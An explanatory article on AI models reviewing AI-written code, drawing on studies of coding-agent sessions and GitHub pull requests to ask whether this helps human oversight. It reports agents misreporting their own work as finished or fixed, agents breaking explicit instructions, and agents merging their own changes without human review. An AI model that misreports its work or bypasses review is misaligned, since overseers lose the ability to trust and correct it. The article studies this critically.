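# Using AI models to review, explain and extend AI-written code, and what this shows about human oversight

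## How AI review of AI-written code works

In AI code review, a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, examines a change to software and reports any problems it finds. Increasingly, a language model also writes the change. A programmer gives a task to a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. The programmer then asks the same model or another one to explain the result, look for faults in it, or build on it. This practice interests AI safety researchers because it resembles scalable oversight, their proposal for using AI systems to help people check work they could not fully check alone.

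### What programmers review, and why

A codebase is all the files that make up a piece of software. Programmers mostly change it a little at a time, and each change is shown as a diff, which lists the lines removed and the lines added. A fault often lies in how the new lines fit with files that the diff does not show.

A test is a short program that runs part of the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. For example, a test might place a £120 order with 10% off and pass only if the shop charges £108. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of.

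On GitHub, the most widely used site for sharing code, a programmer proposes merging a change into the shared code by opening a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that a pull request gathers the diff, the test results and a line-by-line discussion in one place. According to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, when the company launched pull requests in 2008, the merge button stayed inactive until at least one other developer had approved the change. In 2025, GitHub still held that whoever presses the button is responsible for the code, even if a model wrote it.

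Having a colleague review a code change does more than catch bugs. *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, a study of teams at Microsoft, found that finding defects was the main motive for review, but that reviews dealt with defects less than people expected. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code through the team and turned up alternative solutions. *Modern Code Review*, a study at Google, drew on 12 interviews, 44 survey responses and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. A researcher's summary of the Google study ranks two benefits well above catching bugs: keeping the codebase consistent and making sure that more than one person knows each part of it. An AI reviewer could catch every bug without spreading that knowledge to a second person.

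Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that human review worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Coding agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its code output per engineer grew 200% in a year, and that customers say many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely.

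### Explaining, reviewing and extending

People use models to review, explain or extend existing code, and each use gives them a different basis for deciding whether to accept the code.

A person can ask a model to explain what code does or why it does it that way. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, suggests asking "How does logging work?" or which unusual cases a given component handles. The answer helps the person judge the code without judging it for them, provided that it describes what the code does and not what somebody meant it to do.

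A person who asks an AI model to review code gets a list of specific alleged faults, each of which they can check against the code. An empty list is harder to use, because the code may be sound or the reviewer may have missed a problem. A long list can also mislead, because a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, according to the same guide.

Asking a model to extend existing code helps a person judge that code less than asking it to review or explain the code. If the addition works, the old code can at least support it, but an agent may also build on a mistake and spread it. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team at OpenAI whose agents wrote every line of a product. The agents copied the codebase's existing patterns, including poor ones, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up.

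freeCodeCamp's *How to unblock AI PR review bottleneck* recounts a case in which the mistake was nearly invisible. An agent had added three new entry points to a web service, with a clean diff and passing tests. The company was moving its user records from an old database to a new one, and new code was supposed to use the new login component. The agent used the old one all three times. The tests passed because the records still existed in both databases.

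### One change, from request to merge

In an invented example, a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to let customers download their past invoices. The agent reads some files and writes about 20 lines of code that take an invoice number from the web address, fetch that invoice from the database, turn it into a PDF and send it. The agent also adds a test in which a customer downloads their own invoice, and the test passes. But the code doesn't check whether the invoice belongs to the customer who is logged in, so anyone who changes the number in the address can read a stranger's invoice.

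The developer may or may not have watched the agent work. Claude Code by default asks permission before it edits files or runs commands, but Anthropic acknowledges in its guide that after the tenth approval people are "just clicking through". GitHub advertises its own agent, Copilot, as able to work while the developer is at lunch.

Some tools do a first review before a pull request exists. Copilot's agent runs its changes through Copilot's code reviewer and revises them before asking a person to look at them. The developer can see this first review in the session logs.

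Once the pull request is open, an AI reviewer starts either automatically or when someone requests it in a comment. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents read the diff and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different class of fault. In the shop example, one agent searches the codebase for other places that fetch invoices. It finds four, all of which go through a function that checks the invoice's owner. The new code skips that function. Another agent flags that a request for an invoice that does not exist might crash the page.

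The reviewer then filters out false alarms by checking each suspicion against how the code behaves. Here it runs two tests. Logged in as one customer, it requests another customer's invoice and receives it, so the first suspicion stands. It then requests an invoice that doesn't exist and gets an ordinary "not found" page, so it drops the second. Some reviewers can only read the code. The reviewer in Junie, an agent made by the programming tools company JetBrains, can open files and search the project but never runs tests.

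The reviewer posts each finding as a comment on the relevant line, with a severity label. Anthropic's service marks each finding as important, minor, or a bug that predates the change. Its reviews take 20 minutes on average and cost $15 to $25. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes a reviewer that posts only problems in the two highest priority classes.

Suppose the shop's lawyers have also decided that customers should not see invoices more than seven years old, and nobody wrote this down in the codebase. Searching the codebase will not reveal the rule. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* gives a sample finding that depended on a written record. The reviewer objects that a page requests fresh data too often, which it can do only because a planning file in the codebase records that an older system allows 50 requests a second.

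A person may now read the comment and judge whether it is right. They may also skip that and reply with an instruction to fix the problem, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools can both do. In other cases, nobody reads the comment. On Lopopolo's team, the agent responds to its reviewers and keeps revising the code until every AI reviewer approves it. In the shop, the agent switches to the function that checks the owner and adds a test with two customers.

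If the project requires approval, somebody must then approve the change. Anthropic's reviewer neither approves nor blocks changes. GitHub's could not satisfy an approval rule either until September 2026, when administrators gained the option to count its approval, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). This option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. When Copilot wrote the change and asks someone to review it, that person's approval does not count towards the requirement and another reviewer must approve, according to GitHub's *Review Copilot output*. Anthropic advises companies to require sign-off from named people, because a simple count of approvals can include a bot's.

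In the shop, a second developer reads the comment and the fix, perhaps remembers the seven-year rule, and merges the change. Some teams have also made this final human review optional. Lopopolo's team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months under a policy that people may review changes but need not, and its agents often merged their own pull requests. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the project's maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Meta's internal system goes further and merges low-risk changes automatically after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) says that the engineers who build Claude Code aim to minimize human review time without increasing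 the number of incidents or of changes they later have to undo.

### Who the reviewer is

The example left open which model did the reviewing, and how much it had seen of the work beforehand.

The simplest way to get an AI review is to ask the model, in the same conversation where it wrote the code, whether it missed anything. The model then reviews the change with its earlier reasoning still in context, including its explanation of why the change is right. *Orchestration patterns*, a set of UT Austin course slides, calls agreement "the easy continuation". In the shop example, the conversation is all about customers downloading their own invoices, which gives the model little reason to consider whether they could download someone else's.

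A fresh session removes that history. The same model starts again with the diff and some review instructions. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) distinguishes a reviewer that sees only the finished work from one that also sees the original request. In both cases the model is unchanged, so it may well miss again anything that its training makes it likely to overlook.

In cross-model review, a model other than the one that wrote the code reviews it. UT Austin's *Cross model verification* recommends this on the grounds that a different model can challenge blind spots that one family of models shares. How well this works needs to be tested, since models from different companies may have learned many of the same habits.

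In cross-product review, one product writes a change and a different product reviews it. A product is a model plus its instructions, search tools and permissions. Two products can run the same model, and one product can offer several, as Copilot's coding agent does. So even when one company's product reviews a change written by another's, the same model may have done both.

### Recall and precision

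Two numbers describe how good a reviewer is. Suppose a change contains 10 real defects, and the reviewer makes 8 reports, of which 6 are correct. Recall is the share of the real defects that the reviewer found:

recall = 6 / 10 = 60%

Precision is the share of its reports that are correct:

precision = 6 / 8 = 75%

The two false reports waste somebody's time. The four missed defects may do more harm, and a person who reads only the reports will not learn of them. Precision is much easier to measure than recall, because anyone can check the reports one by one, whereas measuring recall requires knowing how many defects the code had. Researchers usually measure recall by planting the defects themselves or by using code whose bugs are already known.

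Developers of AI reviewers can choose between catching more bugs and raising fewer false alarms. In a 2025 talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz of OpenAI explained that a model told to report every possible issue finds more bugs but raises more false alarms, while a model told to report only serious and certain bugs finds fewer but raises fewer false alarms. She considers a comment worth making if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort of checking it plus the harm of its being wrong.

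Song had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of work, ten of them code and the rest documents and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. In a fresh session that saw only the finished work, recall was 27.1% and precision was 31.5%. A single review in the original conversation did about as well, with recall of 28.3% and precision of 26.2%, and the difference on a combined score was not statistically significant. A second review in that conversation did significantly worse than the fresh session on the combined score, with recall of 22.7% and precision of 21.0%. These figures are rough because a program matched reports to planted errors by line number and keywords, so a report of a genuine error that Song had not planted would count as false. Song also discarded one run because he could not confirm that its records were the model's own output.

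### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep human judgement of AI work reliable as the work becomes harder for people to check. For code, Trębacz describes the aim as making people's ability to verify code grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. The hope is that a critique, a written account of what is wrong with a piece of work, is easier to check than the work itself, and there are formal arguments for why it might be. With the invoice comment, for example, a developer who would never have looked for the four other places that fetch invoices can confirm the fault in a minute. Other comments are harder to check. Trębacz recalls dismissing one on her own code and finding, after an hour of investigation, that the reviewer was right. She also reports that developers have begun to rely on the AI reviewer's approval as if it showed that code was safe to release,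 which is overreliance when their own checking would have found a fault.

Whether the practice supports the proposal depends on how often people have AI models check AI-written code, and on whether those checks help the person who accepts or rejects the code judge it better than they would have alone. Better code would not show that the person's judgment improved, because a loop of agents can improve code that no person reads.

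## Recorded sessions: what developers ask coding agents to do

Reading developers' prompts is the most direct way to find out how often they have a model check AI-written code. Some developers now publish full records of their sessions with coding agents, and researchers have sorted hundreds of thousands of these prompts by purpose. Developers often ask agents to explain code but ask for a review much less often. It is far harder to tell whether a person or a model wrote the code they ask about.

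### How SWE-chat collects and labels sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, which store projects' files and their history. The sessions contain over 229,000 prompts from developers and 2 million actions by agents, such as opening a file or running a command.

The dataset comes from developers who use Entire, an open-source tool that saves each conversation with an agent in the project's repository. When a developer commits a set of changes to the project's history, Entire links the commit to the session and works out which lines the agent wrote and which the developer wrote. The researchers search GitHub for public repositories with these records, keep those whose licences allow copying, and remove personal details and passwords.

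The dataset over-represents people who like trying new tools and don't mind strangers reading their prompts, and it leaves out private company code. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, and about 69% come from a single agent, Claude Code. The dataset also omits sessions in which the developer gave up on the agent's work and committed nothing, so agents probably look more successful in it than they are.

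To label prompts by purpose, two of the researchers wrote definitions, then independently labelled 90 prompts and agreed on 75.6% of them. After settling their disagreements, they had 100 prompts with agreed labels, which they used to test about ten language models. The best one, Qwen3.5-27B, matched 76% of the agreed labels and then labelled the rest of the dataset. So roughly one label in four may be wrong, or at least open to dispute, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

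The model gave each prompt exactly one label, based only on the prompt's text and not on the conversation around it. A prompt like "yes, do the second one" can't be classified without that conversation, which helps explain why "other" is the largest category, at 31.5% of prompts.

### What the prompts ask for

The most common specific purpose was understanding existing code or behaviour, at 18.2% of prompts. Version control, which includes making commits and merging changes, accounted for 12.6%, and creating new code and debugging accounted for 12.1% each. Developers less often asked agents to restructure code, write tests or connect systems.

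These figures are shares of prompts, not of work. A developer may ask five quick questions about a feature that took one prompt to build. In sessions recorded up to March 2026, the agent worked for an average of 4.1 minutes on a prompt to write code and 2.4 minutes on a prompt to understand or test code.

Agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41.1% of sessions, a pattern Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. In 33.9%, the developer and the agent both contributed, and in the remaining 25.0%, the developer wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Many of these developers therefore work on projects where agents write most of the new code, so any question about recent work on such a project is likely to be about model-written code.

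Developers throw away a lot of the code that agents write. Of all the lines that agents produced, 59.4% reached a commit, but the lines that didn't include some that the agent later rewrote itself. Of the lines that remained when the agent finished, 65.4% reached a commit. People deleted 29.8% of all the lines that agents produced. Baumann and colleagues could calculate these figures only for the 47.7% of sessions that they could match cleanly to commits.

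In vibe coding sessions, 65.0% of the agent's lines survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where developer and agent both wrote code. The agents may have done better work in the vibe coding sessions, or the developers may have looked less closely. Results from Semgrep, a program that scans code for known risky patterns, favour the second explanation. It found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 where developer and agent shared the writing and 0.12 where the developer wrote everything. But people may also choose vibe coding for different kinds of project, so the gap can't be attributed to less scrutiny alone.

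### Where the requests for review went

SWE-chat has no label for review. The labelling model could reasonably classify a request like "check the invoice page for security problems" as "test", because the definition of that label includes verifying correctness, or as "understand", "debug" or "other". In an appendix, Baumann and colleagues combine "understand" and "test" under the name "code reviewing". That group also includes people learning how an unfamiliar project works and people asking for new tests, so its size doesn't show how often developers ask for review.

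Some reviews may not have their own prompt. In 48% of Claude Code sessions, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent, another agent that works on one part of the job and reports back. In 28%, it used a skill, a saved set of instructions for a recurring task. Either could carry out a review, but Baumann and colleagues do not break these counts down by purpose.

The researchers also processed the data in a way that further hides such reviews. According to SALT-NLP's *Dataset Card for SWE-chat*, which documents the first release, text that a skill adds to the conversation counts as a system message, and only user prompts receive a purpose label. Reviews that a developer starts with a saved command might therefore not count toward any of the percentages above. A separate topic analysis also excluded skill commands and prompts shorter than 30 characters, such as "review this change".

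Context would have helped classify the remaining prompts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) coded 380 prompts for several things, including whether the developer was asking the agent to check its work, and read each prompt together with the agent's previous response. That response makes it easy to classify a prompt like "are you sure?", which is nearly impossible to classify alone.

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of chats inside code editors, does have a label for review. It covers 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to Cursor or GitHub Copilot between September 2024 and March 2026. The developers had exported these chats with a tool called SpecStory and put them in public repositories. A model labelled the messages and could give each one several labels. It did fairly well against 400 messages labelled by people, scoring 0.80 out of 1 on a measure that combines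 precision and recall.

Developers in this sample asked the agent to explain existing code more often than they asked it to check the code. Questions about how the project works made up 8.19% of messages, three times the 2.74% that requested code review. Validation as a whole, which includes code review and requests to run the software and inspect the results, made up 3.99%.

Developers could have had much of their code reviewed even though only 2.74% of messages were review requests. A developer who sends 30 messages while building a feature and then requests one review of the whole feature has had all of its code reviewed, but only one message in 31 was a review request. The model was probably the only reviewer available to many of these developers, since 67.3% of the repositories had a single contributor.

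Developers may also ask for little review in chat because they get it on the pull request. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions of agents that run on GitHub's servers, collected from 40,565 repositories without developers having to install anything. Requests for a Copilot code review started 5.6% of these sessions. Nearly all of those requests fall between 24 November and 8 December 2025, and GitHub seems to have logged reviews as agent sessions only during that period, so the 5.6% isn't a usage rate.

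Of the 54,299 sessions in the fortnight, 35,080 were review requests, almost twice as many as all other kinds of session combined. Automatic settings, rather than a person clicking a button, may have triggered some of these requests. Any person or model could have written the changes under review.

### Who wrote the code under discussion

SWE-chat labels a question such as "How does the invoice page find the customer?" as "understand" whether a colleague or an agent wrote the page. The authorship figures don't show who wrote the code being asked about, because they describe the code that the developer committed in connection with the session, and the question may be about much older code. A developer who wrote every committed line may still have spent an hour of the session asking about code that an agent wrote last month.

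A rough estimate should be possible from the public data. The first release records whether the agent, the developer or both wrote each commit's changes to each file, and which file the agent opened in each action. A researcher could find the files agents opened in response to prompts labelled "understand" and look up who had written the earlier changes to them. This would work only for changes made after the developer installed Entire, and files with mixed authorship would stay ambiguous.

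The names attached to commits are a poor measure of how much code agents write. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, found that 57.1% of the 205 repositories in SWE-chat's first release had no commits attributed to AI over their lifetimes. Baumann and colleagues compared the code line by line and found that agents wrote 55.3% of committed lines on average. The two figures cover different periods and different releases of the data, but the most likely reason for most of the gap is that developers commit the agent's code under their own names.

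Leith avoided the problem by studying a project with no human-written code, so any question about the project's code was about AI-written code. Claude wrote all 21,000 lines of a tool that recovers data formats from Apple's software, and all of its tests, over 25 sessions and 678 instructions from the user. Using an extended version of the labels from the editor study, Leith found that comprehension accounted for 25.7% of what the user asked for and validation for 18.73%.

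Those shares are about three times and nearly five times the shares for editor chats. People plausibly ask more questions about code they didn't write and request more checks on it. But this is one project on an obscure and difficult subject, and the user worked with an agent in a terminal rather than an editor's chat panel. The figures are best read as a sign of how common the practice can become when a model writes all the code.

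Leith also checked Claude's answers against the software. Claude was accurate 91.1% of the time when it explained how existing code worked and 79.4% of the time when it proposed a fix to the design. One reply can make several claims, and roughly one reply in four or five contained at least one error. Someone who uses such explanations to decide whether code is acceptable will fairly regularly rely on a false statement.

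Tests that Claude had written caught errors in 14.3% of its pieces of new code before the code was committed, without anyone reviewing it. Studies that look only at finished commits would miss both these errors and the checks that found them.

Developers can also copy one model's output into a conversation with another and ask what is wrong with it. *RealSWE* (2026), a test for coding agents, took the first prompt from each of more than 6,000 SWE-chat sessions. It removed pasted model output, text from other tools, small talk and anything else that didn't ask for programming work, and kept 718 prompts. This shows that pasting happens but not how often, because the totals don't separate pasted model output from the other material removed.

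Developers normally pasted code into early chatbots, which could not open their files. Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, studied 82,845 conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. They started with a larger public collection and kept every conversation in which the model's reply contained a block of code. That rule suits a study of the code models write, but it makes the data less suited to studying review, because it excludes conversations in which someone pasted in code and got back only a written explanation or a list of faults.

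In those older conversations, people mostly did the critique themselves. Users most often prompted fixes to errors in the model's code by pointing out the mistake and asking for a correction (22.8%). Targeted questions came next, at 16.9%.

### Objections as evidence of checking

Developers in SWE-chat also often object to what agents do. In Claude Code sessions, the only ones Baumann and colleagues used for this analysis, developers objected to the agent's work after it had finished in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent while it was still working in another 4.5%. The paper's summary rounds the total of 50.2% to 50%.

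The definition of an objection includes changes of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead" and "on second thought, skip the tests", so an objection doesn't always mean that the developer found a fault. The labels are also rough, since the model that assigned them distinguished objections from other prompts correctly in 79% of test cases. Baumann and colleagues chose it over a somewhat better model because it was much cheaper to run.

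An objection also doesn't mean that the developer read the code. Someone can report that a button still doesn't work without opening any files. User interface work was one of the two topics with the most objections, at 74%, and mistakes in it are often visible on the screen. The invoice page from the previous section would have drawn no objection, because it worked for the customer testing it.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions for what they call misalignment, a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. Of these sessions, 5,785 come from SWE-chat's first release, and the rest come from the same export tool as the editor study. The paper therefore gives a closer look at much the same population, but it isn't an independent check on the findings from SWE-chat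 or the editor study.

A language model picked out 29,896 possible breakdowns, and a second pass threw out almost half of them for lack of evidence. Of a sample of 200 from the 16,118 that remained, human reviewers judged 93% to be genuine. In 38.33% of the breakdowns the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 26.95% it had misread what the developer wanted. Faulty code accounted for only 17.82%. (One breakdown could count under several headings.)

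In 22.58% of the breakdowns, the agent misreported its own work, typically by saying that something was finished or fixed when it wasn't. Breakdowns per turn became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports made up a growing share of them. A developer who asks an agent whether its own code is sound is therefore relying on a system that, in some cases, has just wrongly said the job was done.

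Tang and colleagues also found that, among breakdowns the records show being resolved, the agent fixed 91.49% only after the developer objected and 2.99% unprompted. These figures overstate how much agents rely on developers to catch their mistakes, because the study counts a breakdown only if the developer objected. If an agent notices and repairs its own mistake before the developer objects, the episode never enters the data, so the true share of self-correction must be higher, perhaps much higher.

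The same rule excludes every defect that the developer failed to notice. These records can therefore be used to study the faults developers catch, but not to calculate what share of all faults they catch. For instance, faulty code made up 8.49% of the breakdowns in terminal sessions and 22.89% in editor sessions. The terminal agents may have written better code, or developers there may have read less of it. Tang and colleagues caution that the agents and the tasks differed between the two settings.

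### Whether people question finished work less

Developers could miss many defects if they tend to trust work that looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) has some evidence on this tendency from a wider group of users. It examined 9,830 multi-turn conversations from one week in January 2026 on Claude.ai, the company's general chat service, and used a model to record which of 11 behaviours each contained, such as checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

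In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as an app, a piece of code or a document. Users gave more direction in these conversations than in others. They were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and to refine the result (by 9.7 points). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (by 3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points).

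These differences are small, and they don't show that a polished appearance made anyone less careful. Anthropic suggests that people may ask for artifacts in tasks where looks matter more than facts, or that they may check the result somewhere else. The second explanation is especially plausible for code, since the obvious way to check a program is to run it, which wouldn't appear in the conversation. Many of the artifacts also aren't code. Anthropic found a similar pattern of behaviours in conversations with Claude Code, but it describes that analysis as preliminary.

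The result is compatible with the frequent objections in SWE-chat, because developers can ask an agent to refine its output without questioning how the code works. For example, a developer can send an agent back ten times until a page looks right and never ask how the page determines whose invoice to show.

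## Public repositories: how often AI reviews code written by AI

Developers' prompts don't include the reviews that happen on pull requests, but GitHub keeps a public record of those reviews for every open project. Researchers have searched this record for AI reviewers' comments on agents' code. In the largest search, about 9% of agent-authored pull requests had an AI review. The rate was about 35% when calculated from the counts in a study of better-known projects. Both figures can be right because the two studies covered different projects and identified AI activity differently.

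### How researchers recognize an agent

GitHub records which account opened a pull request, but that often isn't enough to tell who wrote the code. Some agents have their own accounts, while others use the account of the developer who runs them and leave at most a line of text in the description.

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) therefore looked for signatures. A signature can be text that a product adds to its output, such as the line Claude Code appends to name Claude as co-author. It can also be an account that only the vendor controls, such as the one used by CodeRabbit, a product that only reviews code.

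Selvanayagam and Ghaleb searched CodAGE, a dataset of GitHub activity linked to coding agents, for the period from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. A first, looser search had found 4,563,819 pull requests that an agent might have written. They set aside 38% of these, nearly always because the only evidence of an agent was the name of the branch, the separate line of work in which someone prepares a change. Agents often start branch names with "codex/" or "cursor/", but a person can type these prefixes too. This left 2,830,284 agent-authored pull requests.

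Strict rules exclude false matches but also miss some real ones. Some agents add no signature, and squash merging, a common practice that combines all of a pull request's commits into one, can remove the signature. The method identifies AI reviewers more reliably than AI authors because the main AI reviewers post from their own accounts.

### The count across all public projects

Of the 2,830,284 pull requests written by AI agents, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. On 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. A different product reviewed the code on 45,269, or 1.6% of all the agent-written pull requests. A few thousand had both kinds of review.

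The practice barely existed at the start of 2025. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 40 pull requests with same-product review and 57 with cross-product review from the first quarter of that year. For the third quarter, the counts were 57,080 and 25,492, respectively. Part of this growth reflects the arrival of new agents. OpenAI released Codex, now one of the most prolific, in May 2025, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). Some details appear in the public log behind CodAGE about three months late, so the counts for the end of 2025 are too low to show whether the growth continued.

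The same data contain about 4.1 million reviews by AI. Unless the 248,641 pull requests averaged more than eight AI reviews each, most AI reviews were of pull requests with no agent's signature. People wrote some of that unsigned code and agents wrote the rest, in unknown proportions. The 248,641 is therefore a minimum, and the 8.8% covers only pull requests with an agent's signature.

### Which products review which

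Whether an agent's work gets reviewed by its own product depends heavily on the product. These are Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's counts of pull requests with an AI review:

| Product that wrote the code | Same-product review | Cross-product review | Same-product share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 | 76.5% |
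| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 | 0.0% |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 | 0.5% |

Copilot reviewed its own code in two-thirds of the AI-reviewed pull requests in the study. Copilot's agent has a built-in reviewer, so many of these reviews may have happened because of how the product works rather than because a developer wanted a check. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb therefore focus on cross-product review.

The figures for Cursor and Claude Code look too low. Tianzhou (2026), in *The State of Coding AI on GitHub*, counted reviews by account and found 27,250 from Cursor and 12,002 from Claude in the 30 days to 10 March 2026. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identify these two products by text the products add, which a review comment may not contain. Claude may well review Claude Code's work much more often than the reported 0.5%.

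In the cross-product group, the most common pairing by far was Codex as author and Copilot as reviewer, with 18,114 cases. Both products may have been running the same model, since public records rarely reveal which model a product was using. (Whether a different model makes a better reviewer is a question for experiments.)

### Why comment counts don't measure quality

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also compared what the reviewers posted. CodeRabbit labels most of its own comments, for example as a potential issue, a suggestion to restructure working code, or a nitpick. Suggestions to restructure made up 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests and 10.5% on Copilot's, while potential issues made up 42.0% and 49.0%, respectively.

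CodeRabbit assigned the labels itself, and nobody checked whether the potential issues were real. Claude Code and Copilot may also have worked on different kinds of task, in different languages and in projects with different settings. The labels are therefore not enough to conclude that Claude Code writes untidy code and Copilot writes buggy code.

The number of comments is no better a measure of whether a product reviews its own agent's code more strictly. Copilot posted an average of 2.35 comments on pull requests by its own agent and 1.49 on those by other products. Devin and Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, showed similar gaps, while Codex showed almost none. But most pull requests in Copilot's two groups drew similar numbers of comments, and a small number with very many raised the same-product average.

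On the invoice page from the first section, a reviewer could leave eight remarks about variable names and miss that customers can read strangers' invoices. A reviewer that posted only the one comment about ownership would be far more useful but score worse on volume. Nobody can calculate recall or precision for these reviews, because the data don't show which defects were real. Developers' responses to the comments provide some evidence, though it is imperfect. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) reports that developers rejected 56.3% of the CodeRabbit reviews it examined.

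### Popular projects

*AIDev* (2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 agent-authored pull requests from 116,211 repositories. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), its compilers identified agents by their accounts, labels that the products attach, and commit details. Most studies of human review use a more detailed subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars. (GitHub users star projects they like or want to find again, so stars are a rough measure of popularity.) Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests in this subset and Claude Code just over 1%.

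*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61.4% of the AI-written code changes it examined. Of those with a review, 58.8% had comments only from AI, 31.1% from both AI and people, and 10.1% only from people.

Duma and colleagues then looked at repositories with both agent-authored and human-authored pull requests in the dataset, to see whether people treat agents' code differently. About one in six of the pull requests that AIDev listed as human-authored were actually by bots or agents, so the researchers first had to remove these from the human group.

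The following shares, calculated from their counts, are of all pull requests in each group, including those without a review:

| Who commented | Agent-authored, all popular projects | Agent-authored, projects with both | Human-authored, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| AI and people | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
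| Any AI | 34.7% | 65.3% | 49.0% |
| Any person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the same projects, people commented on agents' pull requests about as often as on other people's. But 25.9% of human comments on agent-authored pull requests merely told an agent to do something, such as fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on human-authored ones.

Excluding those instructions and messages to other automated tools, human-authored pull requests that any person commented on averaged 2.4 human comments, and agent-authored ones averaged 1.4. Some of these comments aren't serious reviews. Duma and colleagues sorted comments by matching patterns of words and counted whatever matched no pattern as human review, including "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). They had tried to separate such remarks from real criticism but gave up because the boundary kept shifting.

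Like the objections in SWE-chat, an instruction to an agent doesn't show whether the developer had read the code. The developer may have read it carefully or merely forwarded an error message.

### Why one study finds 9% and the other 35%

According to Duma and colleagues' counts, 11,659 of the 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in popular projects (35%) had AI comments. That is about four times the 8.8% that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found.

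The choice of projects probably explains much of the gap. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb included every public project, and many of those are experiments that only one person will ever use. A project with 100 stars is more likely to have set up an AI reviewer. In Duma and colleagues' own table, restricting the same data to projects with both kinds of author raises the share with an AI comment from 35% to 65%.

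The detection methods also tend to make Duma and colleagues' count higher than Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted a review only if it bore the signature of one of 12 products. Duma and colleagues divided all comments between agents and people, so they could include AI reviewers outside that list, and perhaps some ordinary bots that only report test results. When an agent replies to a person's comment on its own pull request, either method might wrongly count the reply as a review.

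Timing should have had the opposite effect. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), the agent-authored pull requests in the popular projects date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they don't cover most of the growth that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb recorded. Working out how much of the gap each cause explains would require running both methods on the same pull requests.

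Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, used a different method to detect who wrote the code and found almost no AI review of AI-written code. They studied 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 projects that use AI reviewers heavily. An AI reviewer started 55.7% of the conversations, but only 0.3% involved AI reviewing an agent's code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own code.

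The 0.3% is so low because Zhong and colleagues counted a pull request as agent-authored only if an agent's account opened it. They counted everything developers submitted under their own names as human-written, including code from Claude Code or Codex. Their 154,469 conversations in which AI reviewed "human-written" code almost certainly include many about code an agent wrote.

The best available figure for how often AI reviews AI-written code in public repositories is 8.8%, though it leaves out unsigned work. The rate is closer to 35% in widely used projects, some of which already routinely used AI to review agents' code by mid-2025.

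### Newer counts

Agents now write far more of the code on GitHub than they did when the researchers collected these data. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft, a figure from its annual report. That was over 40% of all pull requests, up from 17% in March.

The mix of products has changed as well. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, counted about 90,500 pull requests with Claude Code's mark on an average weekday between May and October 2026, compared with 28,200 for Codex and 2,700 for Copilot's agent. Most of the AI-reviewed pull requests in Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data came from Copilot and hardly any came from Claude Code, so an average across them is a poor guide to what happens now.

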